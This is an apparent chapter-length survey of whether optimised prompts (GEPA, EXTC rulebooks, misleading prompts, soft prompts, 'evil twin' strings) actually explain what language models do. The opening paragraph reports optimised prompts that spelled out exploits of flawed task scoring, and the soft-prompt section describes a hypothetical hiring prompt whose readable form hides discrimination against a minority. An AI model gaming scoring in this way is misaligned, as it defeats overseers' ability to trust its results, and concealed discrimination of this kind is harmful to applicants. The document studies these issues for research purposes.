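GEPA doesn't change the model's weights, so anything it learns has to be in the prompt. The post *prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* argues that any strategy GEPA finds, including an unwanted one, must therefore be written in the prompt. According to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team tested this on tasks with flawed scoring that a model could exploit. The optimised prompts described the exploits in plain language. Deleting those descriptions improved the model's behaviour and kept its legitimate gains.

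But a prompt can also change what a model does without describing the change. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that describes the task correctly but ruins performance. On 30 competition maths problems, this prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. It added only trivia, such as that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Most of the model's responses then ended with the placeholder "final answer" instead of an actual answer. Nobody could have predicted this effect by reading the prompt, even though every sentence in it is readable.

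Even a sensible prompt can give the wrong impression of why it works. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, tested GEPA on two reasoning models that they ran locally, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, GEPA did not help either model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt unchanged. On 250 maths problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen.

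Giummarra and colleagues then looked at the 18 problems that DeepSeek got right only with the new prompt. In 12 cases, the model had originally run out of tokens before giving an answer. In the other six, its original answer had been right but in the wrong format, such as "E" instead of "(E)". They found no case in which the prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. DeepSeek's improvement came from the prompt's advice about how to present an answer, but a reader could easily credit its mathematical reminders instead, such as those about determinants.

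Some instructions are also there by chance. If a search tries k prompts on n examples and keeps the best, the winner will look better than the starting prompt even when none of them is. Giummarra and colleagues estimate this lucky gain as roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{2 \ln k}$$

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between the two prompts' scores. For DeepSeek's multi-paragraph questions, n was 100, k was 9 and σ was 18.1 points, which gives 3.8 points. The actual gain during the search was only 1.3, and on new questions the prompt scored 0.8 points worse than the starting prompt. One of its instructions was to answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" and not just "8,211". This looks like a convention of the dataset but probably comes from a handful of examples.

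*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse case, in which GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% and the original prompt 62.4%, and attributes the drop to overfitting to a small training set. In *ESPO* (2026), by contrast, GEPA started from deliberately bad prompts and raised the average score over seven datasets from 31.1% to 70.9%. A newer method reached 74.7%. Its prompt was also about 40% shorter than GEPA's on the one dataset for which the paper compares them, so much of GEPA's prompt was probably unnecessary.

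A reader can't easily tell which parts of a long, optimised prompt are necessary. Melcer and colleagues tested their logic prompt by removing one section at a time, and also by using each section alone. Of its eight sections, only the one that discouraged "unknown" made a clear difference. This kind of test requires running every version of the prompt, because the combined effect of two instructions can't be worked out from their separate effects.

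### A rulebook made of separate rules

*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a model apply each instruction separately. Its system, EXTC, first learns a rulebook. Each rule either predicts one particular label or abstains. For example, one rule predicts that a hospital patient will be readmitted if they go home with cancer that is unstable or under intensive treatment. If every rule abstains, the system predicts a default label, here "not readmitted". When there are two labels, a prediction from any one rule overrides the default, and when there are three, a fixed order of priority settles conflicts between rules.

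The rulebook starts out empty. The program goes through the training texts in batches of 30 and does the following for each batch:

1. If a rule fired when it shouldn't have, a language model suggests exceptions and writes a narrower version of the rule.
2. If no rule fired and the default was wrong, the model describes what the rulebook missed and writes new rules.
3. The new rules and new versions join a pool, which also keeps all the earlier ones.
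4. GPT-4.1 mini applies each new rule to 400 validation texts, and the program stores the verdicts.
5. The program chooses a set S of at most eight rules from the pool, aiming for the highest value of

$$\text{macro-F1}(S) - \lambda \, \frac{|S|}{n}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. |S| is the number of rules in the set, and n is the number of validation texts. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1, so each extra rule has to raise macro-F1 by more than 1/400, or 0.0025, to be worth including. After six batches, the hospital rulebook had four rules.

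The stored verdicts make step 5 cheap. Here is an invented example with four patients, of whom the first two were readmitted:

| Rule | Patient 1 (readmitted) | Patient 2 (readmitted) | Patient 3 | Patient 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unstable cancer | fires | | | |
| B: catheter after surgery | | fires | | |
| C: any history of cancer | fires | | fires | |

Filling in this table takes 12 model calls, one for each pair of rule and patient. The program can then score any combination of rules from the table. Rules A and B together classify all four patients correctly, while A and C miss patient 2 and wrongly flag patient 3. Adding a fourth rule would take only four more calls.

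Testing m rules separately on n texts takes m × n calls, so 40 rules and 400 texts take 16,000. There are about 100 million ways to choose up to eight of the 40 rules, and testing each combination as a complete prompt would take about 40 billion calls. Even with the table, the program doesn't check every combination. It builds sets one rule at a time and continues only with the 15 best sets of each size, so it can miss the best combination.

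### From the rulebook to a small model

Applying the rulebook takes one call to a fairly large model for each pair of rule and text. The other two stages therefore train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to classify the texts on its own.

In the second stage, distillation, the teacher model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the whole rulebook with each training text and writes out its reasoning and a label. It gets up to four attempts per text, and the program keeps the first one with the correct label. The small student model learns to produce the same reasoning and label from the text alone. The third stage trains the student further with reinforcement learning. The student answers each text eight times and receives a reward for every correct label. Most of this training uses texts that the student sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, because it learns nothing from a text when all eight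 rewards are equal.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. The tasks are to decide whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement (or doesn't address it), to predict from reviewers' comments whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper, and to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient returned to hospital. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| | Contracts | Paper reviews | Readmission |
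|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no rulebook | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| Stage 1: rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Stage 2: distillation | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| Stage 3: reinforcement learning | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on labels only | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

The total gains (0.108, 0.036 and 0.135) are all statistically significant, but the gains from some individual steps are not. For example, the rulebook's gain of 0.006 on paper reviews could easily be chance. Ordinary training on the labels does nearly as well (last row), so the main reason to use EXTC would be its explanations.

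GEPA matched the rulebook on contracts but scored only 0.450 on readmission, close to the 0.44 a classifier would get by predicting that no patient is readmitted. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GEPA was optimising plain accuracy. With 22% of patients readmitted, always predicting "not readmitted" is 78% accurate.

### How they judged the explanations

Each benchmark includes evidence for the correct label, such as the relevant passage of the contract or a summary of the patient's risk factors. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with this evidence in two ways. A fact-checking model estimated the probability that the evidence supported each sentence of the reasoning, and another language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the reasoning tied the label to the evidence.

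The two measures can disagree. On readmission, distillation raised the rating from 3.65 to 4.29 but lowered the fact-checking score from 0.178 to 0.057. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a change in style, in which the student repeats less of the evidence and argues more directly for its conclusion. Among the reinforcement learning variants on readmission, the highest fact-checking score (0.080) came from a failed version that hardly ever predicted readmission.

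Neither measure tests faithfulness, because both use the kind of comparison with correct answers that Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out. Both also score the reasoning about individual texts, so they don't show whether the rulebook describes the classifier.

### What the rulebook explains

In the first stage, the rulebook is part of the classifier. If this stage predicts that a patient will be readmitted, at least one rule applied, and a doctor can look up which. Deleting that rule has a predictable effect because the other rules' results stay the same. But most patients are not readmitted, and when the classifier correctly predicts this, the only explanation is that none of the four rules applied.

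GPT-4.1 mini still has to interpret each rule, and some of them are vague. The cancer rule mentions a "fragile course" and "very close follow-up", and has five exceptions. One rule for paper reviews is titled "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", which sounds like a reason to accept a paper, but the rule predicts rejection. Zhou and colleagues note that the title describes the rule's exceptions. A person applying this rule as written might well reach different verdicts from the model.

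For contracts, the model's own prediction can also affect whether a rule fires. The model is instructed to work out which of the three labels is right, then report the rule's label only if it matches. A rule could therefore fire because the model would have chosen that label anyway, even if the rule's wording had little influence, and the program doesn't record why a rule fired.

After distillation, the classifier no longer reads the rulebook. The rulebook is then part of the history of the training data, and there are several reasons why the student might not follow it:

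- The teacher read all the rules at once, so it could weigh them differently from the first stage, in which each rule had its own call.
- The teacher's instructions were to use the rulebook as "internal guidance" and not to name any rules. The student's reasoning therefore doesn't identify the rule behind a decision, if there was one.
- The program kept only correct answers. On the readmission data, the teacher failed all four attempts for about a fifth of the texts, and the student saw none of these during distillation.
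- In the third stage, the reward depends only on the label. A student that abandoned a rule and got more labels right would earn more.

Zhou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the student has internalised the rules and remains faithful to them. In one of their examples, a patient with suspicious spots on the liver went home to wait for biopsy results. Without a rulebook, GPT-4.1 mini predicted readmission. The student correctly predicted no readmission, on the grounds that nothing indicated active cancer and no intensive treatment was in progress. This answer fits the cancer rule, but a model could also have learned to answer this way from the labels.

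A better test compares the predictions of the student with those of the rulebook classifier from the first stage. These are percentages of all test texts, and the last two columns are for the final student:

| | Agreement after distillation | Agreement after reinforcement learning | Only the student is right | Only the rulebook is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 89.9 | 84.6 | 10.2 | 4.4 |
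| Paper reviews | 89.0 | 89.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Readmission | 86.5 | 87.1 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the rulebook describes most of the student's decisions. The agreement is higher than chance. If two binary classifiers were wrong on 20% and 16% of texts, and their errors were unrelated, they would agree about 70% of the time. But some texts are hard for any classifier, so errors are usually related, and two models that learned the same task separately could also agree well above 70%.

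It would help to know how often the rulebook agrees with a student trained without it. Zhou and colleagues trained such students, using a teacher that didn't have the rulebook, but they report only the students' scores. After reinforcement learning, these students scored 0.846 on contracts and 0.817 on paper reviews, compared with 0.851 and 0.825 for students whose teacher had the rulebook, so a model can evidently learn nearly everything it needs for these two benchmarks from other sources. The gap was larger on readmission, 0.607 compared with 0.652, so the rulebook probably had more influence on what the student learned for that task.

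The rulebook is also least informative where the student improved on it. On contracts, the student corrects the rulebook's label for about one text in ten, and for those texts the rulebook's explanation is wrong too. Zhou and colleagues try to fill this gap by collecting the student's correct reasoning on texts the teacher got wrong, grouping it by strategy and having a language model write new rules. On hard test cases, GPT-4.1 mini did better with these rules than with none. The new rules are therefore useful, but they could lead to the right labels without reflecting the student's reasoning.

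A hospital that needs to trace every prediction to a rule could use the first stage alone, but this would lower macro-F1 from 0.652 to 0.597 and cost more to run. The student costs $0.26 per thousand discharge summaries, while a single GPT-4.1 mini prompt without the rulebook costs $1.73. The rulebook uses one prompt for each of its four rules.

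## Does a model that succeeds with a prompt do what the prompt says?

EXTC's rulebook explains a prediction only if the model applies the rules as written. Right answers alone don't show that a model is doing the task its prompt describes, though people tend to think they do. That conclusion also depends on the model doing worse with a prompt that describes something else.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested the premise that a model that succeeds with a prompt does what the prompt says. It used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from a report that nobody has found any there yet.

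### Thirty ways to ask a question

They wrote over 30 templates by hand before testing any of them. Each template combines the two sentences with some other text, and the model answers "yes" or "no".

| Type | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that |
| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
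| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. |
| Empty | (none) |

Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned most of the models on 4 to 256 labelled examples in a single template, then tested them with that template. GPT-3 received 16 examples in its prompt. T0 and T0++ had already been trained on hundreds of written prompts, but none for this task. These are some of the median accuracies, in percent. A model that always answers "yes" would score 52.7.

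| Model | Examples | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (235M weights) | 32 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| T0 (3B) | 32 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| T0++ (11B) | 16 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | below 50 |

When the models had examples to learn from, none of them did significantly better with instructive prompts than with irrelevant ones. Misleading prompts often lowered scores by a few points, but which kind was worse varied by model. Only the empty prompts were clearly worse for nearly every model.

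Given no examples, T0++ scored 78% with "Is this grammatically correct?" and 77% with "Are we justified in saying that". Every sentence in the dataset is grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ clearly wasn't judging grammar, so success with a prompt doesn't show that a model does what the prompt says.

The same problem affects the good prompts. T0's median score was 75.5% with instructive prompts and 76.0% with irrelevant ones, so its success with instructive prompts gives no reason to think that the meaning of the instructions mattered. Much lower scores with other prompts would have been evidence that T0 was following the instructions. T0 may still have been judging whether one sentence follows from the other, but showing this would take evidence other than the prompt's wording.

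### Replies

One reply is that the examples had already conveyed the task. A model trained on 32 labelled pairs of sentences doesn't need an instruction, so the prompt's wording should matter more without examples. It did for T0++, whose zero-shot accuracy (without examples) averaged 82% with instructive prompts, 73% with moderately misleading ones, 64% with extremely misleading ones and 58% with irrelevant ones. With "Is this French?" it scored 48%, close to the 47.3% it would get by always answering "no", so it may well have been following that instruction. Despite these averages, the grammar question still did as well as some of the instructive prompts. For the smaller T0, instructive and misleading prompts showed no clear difference even without examples.

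Webson and Pavlick argue that the models did not ignore the prompts, because empty prompts would then have done as well as the others. Some of the benefit came from punctuation, however. The irrelevant templates put the second sentence in quotation marks and added a question mark, and removing these marks made ALBERT and T0 substantially worse. An irrelevant prompt can therefore help by showing the model which part of the text is the question.

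The answer words also mattered, often more than the template. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped, so that "no" meant that the sentence followed. T0 learned much faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog".

The original study assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant and misleading prompts. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this on crowd workers without showing them examples. With irrelevant prompts, people mostly judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, as the models did. This seems reasonable, because a passage followed by a quoted sentence and a question mark suggests that task anyway. Success with an irrelevant prompt therefore doesn't suggest that a model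 is defective, though it does show that the model didn't need the instruction.

People and models differed on the misleading prompts. The researchers tested these prompts on pairs of sentences for which the instructed task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model was doing. When the question was whether two sentences had the same meaning, people always answered it. T0++ and GPT-4 always did the inference task instead, and GPT-3.5 did so 60% of the time. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 was the most similar to people, but its results varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

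### Random labels in the examples

Similarly, a model that classifies reviews correctly after seeing 16 labeled examples may not have learned from them which reviews get which label. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. They tested six models, each used in two ways, on 26 datasets, and average performance dropped by no more than five points in nearly every case.

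They then changed other parts of the examples. When the models had to predict the label directly, using random English words as labels lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the texts with unrelated ones usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing which labels were possible and what the texts looked like. The models had presumably already learned how to do sentiment and similar tasks.

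*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked at 17 classification datasets separately and found large differences that the earlier averages had hidden. On average, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points, but on a hate speech dataset, GPT-J did 80 points worse with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. On most of the datasets where labels hardly mattered, the model did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much.

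Random labels are also a weak test because, with only two possible labels, half of them are correct by chance. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) instead flipped all of the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative", but still scored the answers against the true labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the flipped examples. Small models barely changed their answers. Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to follow flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-trained versions never did clearly worse than guessing.

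### Do newer models follow instructions?

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked five Qwen3.5 models for something other than the usual answer. The models had to choose a wrong option in a reading test, give the opposite of a film review's sentiment, or double the result of an arithmetic problem. The failure rate below is how often a model still gave the usual answer, as a percentage of the items it got right under normal instructions.

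| Weights | Wrong option | Opposite sentiment | Doubled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model labelled 82% of the film reviews correctly when asked for the sentiment and 83% when asked for the opposite. For that model, a high score with "classify the sentiment" is no evidence that the instruction had any effect. The largest model usually did what it was asked, though not always. The 9B model's results for film reviews depended heavily on which of three wordings the researchers used. (The two smallest models solved fewer than one in ten of the arithmetic problems, so their rates in the last column rest on very few cases.)

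Long prompts full of definitions are harder to follow. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied codebooks, which social scientists use to define the categories they sort texts into. One codebook has eight categories of protest, including "rally" and "march". They attached each definition to a different label, so the definition of a rally might now belong to "march". A model that follows the definitions should then use the new labels.

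Mistral-7B kept the original label for 55.8% of the protest reports and used the new one for 10.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times as large, kept the original label for 57.0% of a smaller sample and used the new one for 24.5%. On a set of sentences from party manifestos, it never used the new label. Fine-tuning two smaller models on human-labelled texts made them more accurate under the normal codebook, but also more likely to keep the original labels when the definitions had moved.

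This test is somewhat harsh, since a person might also suspect that a codebook defining "march" as a rally contains a mistake. Still, the results suggest that these models often rely on what they already associate with the label names, even though anyone reading the normal codebook would assume that its definitions explain the model's labels. A rulebook like EXTC's could have the same problem if its labels are words such as "accept" and "reject", which the model already associates with meanings.

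Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026. The Qwen results suggest that those models would obey a short, unusual instruction more often. But a model's ability to follow instructions doesn't show that it needed a particular instruction to do well.

### Controls for a found prompt

The first consequence for auto-prompts is that a search should score them zero-shot, because worked examples can hide the effect of the wording, as they did in iPrompt's ranking. But the inputs and answer words can still give the task away, so a good zero-shot score is not enough. It needs at least two comparisons:

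- *An irrelevant prompt* of the same length and with the same punctuation. If it does as well, the meaning of the found prompt was not what helped.
- *A negated or opposite prompt*, tested on inputs for which it requires a different answer. If the model's answers don't change, the model is not following the part of the prompt that changed.

Suppose a search on pairs of numbers returns the prompt "Add the inputs" for three different models. The numbers below are invented and exclude pairs such as "2 2", whose sum and product are equal.

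| Prompt | Percentage of answers that are | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs | sums | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| No prompt | sums | 20 | 88 | 20 |
| Water the plants | sums | 22 | 89 | 24 |
| Multiply the inputs | sums | 2 | 86 | 85 |
| Multiply the inputs | products | 88 | 3 | 4 |

The first row would lead to the same conclusion about all three models. The others show that the prompt has a different role in each:

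- Model A follows the instruction. It adds when asked to add and multiplies when asked to multiply. (It could still be looking up the answers in memorised tables.)
- Model B adds whatever the prompt is. The search could have returned almost any sentence, and "Add the inputs" probably won by luck. With 100 test pairs, a difference of one or two points is well within sampling error.
- Model C needs a sentence about the inputs, but the verb makes no difference. Perhaps the word "inputs" prompts it to do arithmetic, and addition is its default.

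For models B and C, "Add the inputs" is still true of the data. But the high score doesn't show this, because model C would also have scored 85% with "Multiply the inputs", which is false.

The last row is important because a low percentage of sums could also mean that the prompt had confused the model. For the same reason, "Multiply the inputs" is a better control than "Do not add the inputs", which allows any answer except the sum. Models may also fail to obey a plain negation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) argues that this can happen even when they understand what they have been told not to do, and *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) found that compliance depends on how the negation is phrased. A model that adds after "Do not add the inputs" may therefore be bad at obeying negations and still be following the original instruction.

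Comparing a found prompt with a single random, irrelevant sentence also gives the found prompt an unfair advantage, because it is the best of many candidates. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. A language model wrote 24 prompts about things like a persona or a ritual, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" or "number" for maths problems. The program kept the best five, had the model write variations, and repeated this for three rounds.

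Over seven sets of questions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 59.8% with a standard request to reason step by step, 68.0% with prompts from PromptWizard, which optimises descriptions of the task, and 73.2% with the irrelevant prompts. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did about as well as PromptWizard's or slightly better. PromptWizard's eight-point gain over the step-by-step request therefore doesn't show that describing the task helped.

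Some of the gain may come from changes in the length or format of the answers. When asked to work step by step, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of one set of maths problems, which is low for such a model. Perhaps many of its answers were too long or in the wrong format, as Giummarra and colleagues found when they examined what GEPA's prompts had improved. A prompt about a ritual could fix that by making the answers shorter, even though it has nothing to do with mathematics. But PromptWizard's prompts could have helped in the same way, and a reader would then have wrongly credited their description of the task. The fairest control is therefore the best irrelevant prompt that an equally long search can find.

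## If an unreadable prompt does the same job, what does the readable one explain?

A prompt about a ritual can work as well as one that describes the task, and sometimes an unreadable string can too. This raises a general objection to treating prompts as explanations. Suppose "Add the inputs" and a string of gibberish lead a model to the same answers. The model can evidently reach those answers without an instruction to add, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether the sentence's meaning played any part when the model read it.

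The objection assumes that the two prompts have the same effect and unrelated meanings, both of which are hard to establish. Prompts that have the same effect on one set of inputs can differ on others, and a string that looks like gibberish may contain half the words of the sentence it replaces.

### Soft prompts that round to any text

The most extreme case involves soft prompts, which one can read as text by rounding each embedding to the nearest token. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the result can be almost any text one chooses. They picked a target text, started the soft prompt at that text's embeddings, and tuned it to minimise

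$$\ell(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert p - e \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here p is the soft prompt, ℓ(p) is its loss on the task (lower when the correct labels are more probable), e is the list of embeddings of the target text, and L is the number of tokens. The second term keeps the soft prompt close to the target. If γ is zero, this is ordinary tuning, and if γ is very large, the prompt can't move away from the target. Khashabi and colleagues mostly used 0.01.

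The experiment used GPT-2 Large and 62 target texts, 32 of which were instructions for other tasks and 30 of which were random sentences from a large text collection. The last column shows how closely the rounded prompt matched the target, measured by F1 on the words. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to irrelevant text | Match with the text |
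|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy and rounded to an instruction to combine "Fact 1 and Fact 2". A second soft prompt graded film reviews about as well as an ordinary one and rounded to a line of code.

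Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five true descriptions of each task and used those as targets. If soft prompts close to a true description worked better, accuracy should have fallen less with these targets. It fell by about 1.5% of its original value on average, much the same as with the irrelevant texts.

This is possible because every token is surrounded by a region of embeddings that round to it. In the toy vocabulary from earlier, the embedding (1.6, 0.5) worked best for addition but rounded to "count". The region may be small, but the model's many layers can amplify small differences within it. The loss in performance was smaller in larger models. On film reviews it fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% with the largest. Very short prompts were harder to match to a target text, and with four tokens the match was below 60%.

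Khashabi and colleagues describe how a company could abuse this by selling a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority, while showing customers a rounded version that reads as a harmless job description. The model processes only the embeddings, not the rounded text. The experiment shows that rounding is a bad way to translate a soft prompt, and gives no reason to think that the line of code would grade film reviews if someone typed it in. iPrompt scores the sentence itself, so this particular problem doesn't affect it.

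### Evil twins

A similar problem does occur with prompts made of real tokens. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that have nearly the same effect as a given readable prompt. They measured the difference in effect by the KL divergence. If p\* is the original prompt and p the candidate, it is

$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)} \left[ \log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p) \right]$$

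where r is a response that the model writes when given p\*, and the E stands for the average over such responses. The distance is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability.

The first logarithm is the same for every candidate p, so minimising the distance means maximising the average of log P(r | p), the log-likelihood of the responses. This is the usual objective of a prompt search, except that here the model itself wrote the dataset, using a prompt the researchers know.

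The distance is sensitive to wording as well as content. In this invented example, a model receives "2 5" with one of three prompts:

| Prompt | "7" | "seven" | "8" | Distance from "Add the inputs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the inputs | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| What do the inputs come to? | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Gibberish | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The paraphrase always leads to the right answer, and the gibberish leads to a wrong one 5% of the time. But the gibberish is much closer to the original prompt, because the paraphrase makes the model spell out the number. So a large distance from the original doesn't mean a readable guess is wrong about the task.

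Melamed and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a collection used to train chatbots, and had Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each. They used GPT-4 to guess each instruction from its responses. They then used GCG to search for a string that made the responses likely, starting either from arbitrary tokens or from GPT-4's guess.

One of the instructions was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." GPT-4's guess, "What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI?", had a distance of 14.0. An optimised string that included "problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI" had a distance of 4.3. These distances are for whole responses. For a 100-token response, 14.0 is 0.14 per token, so each token is typically about 13% less probable than with the original instruction. With the optimised string, each token is typically about 4% less probable.

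The search beat GPT-4's guess on 92% of the instructions when it started from that guess, but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. So the best twins were edited versions of a readable prompt.

The comparison also favoured the search, which could test large numbers of strings, while GPT-4 had to guess without seeing any scores. The original instruction is also readable, and it has a distance of zero. The experiment shows that unreadable prompts can come close to readable ones, but not that readable prompts are worse at reproducing a model's behaviour.

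Penalising disfluent text produced strings with fewer odd tokens, but they were further from the original than the unpenalised strings on 70% of the instructions. They were still closer to the original than GPT-4's guess on 81%. Restricting the search to common English tokens removed many of the special characters and did not significantly change the distance, so the foreign fragments are apparently not essential.

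### Twins that work on other models

Melamed and colleagues also gave the 100 strings found with Vicuna-7B to other models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original instruction. Vicuna-7B itself got the top rating for 71 of the strings, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36.

This weakens an argument in favour of iPrompt. Its prompts worked better on other models than AutoPrompt's did, which seemed to be a sign that they described the task. But evil twins can also transfer to other models, so transfer doesn't require a readable description.

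Strings tuned to Vicuna-7B do at least as well on Gemini Pro. If they relied on quirks of Vicuna-7B, they should have mostly failed on other models. More likely, many of them contain enough of the instruction for a capable model to infer the rest.

The string for "Name two ways to aerate soil" supports this. It was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a distance of 3.7, while GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a distance of 19.4. "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the unreadable string includes "aerate soil", "two" and "ways". It preserves more of the meaning than GPT-4's readable guess, which leaves out the number and adds a garden.

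### The parts of an unreadable prompt

Even the strange tokens in a twin seem to matter, rather than being noise around a few important words. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for "unknown", and on the whole this changed the effect of the twins more than that of the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied this in more detail in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They recorded how the model Pythia-6.9B continued passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuations. This gave them 208 strings to examine. One passage ended by introducing a quote from a Slant Magazine critic, with the word "wrote," and an opening quotation mark. The model continued with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The string that produced the same sentence included "Ryan", "critics" and "embry",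 and also ended with an opening quotation mark.

They first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. Many of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation or bits of code. The search has to fill all ten places, so some tokens are probably there only to reach that length.

They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, but the number varied enormously, with a median of 15 and a mean of 303. Rakotonirina and colleagues divide the tokens into two groups:

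- *Fillers* have many substitutes, mostly unrelated in meaning. The model needs some token in that place, but it hardly matters which.
- *Keywords* have few substitutes, and these tend to be related. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", for example, and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

This may partly explain the earlier result with the "unknown" marker. A filler can have hundreds of substitutes, but if the marker isn't one of them, replacing the filler with it would make the filler look essential.

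The researchers could almost never delete or replace a string's last token without changing the continuation. The last token also usually formed a natural pair with the continuation's first word, whereas most neighbouring tokens within the strings never occur together in the model's training text. A string can thus look like gibberish and still end in a way that makes the next word quite predictable.

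Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. This tendency was weak overall. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the continuation's new word than to its old one in 59% of cases.

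The four authors also marked the tokens that seemed important for the continuation. These tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so people can partly tell which tokens matter. However, the authors could see the continuation while labelling, and it's much easier to notice that "critics" fits a sentence about a film than to predict the sentence from the string.

Shuffling the tokens destroyed the strings' effect even when the last token stayed in place, so the strings are not just lists of keywords. Some of the loss is probably because shuffling breaks up words that consist of several tokens.

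### Readable prompts have idle words too

Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the deletions on the original Wikipedia passages. On average they could remove about 24 of 39 tokens without changing the continuation. One passage ended with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model produced the same continuation without "the Government for", although a reader would assume that it mattered who was being asked for money.

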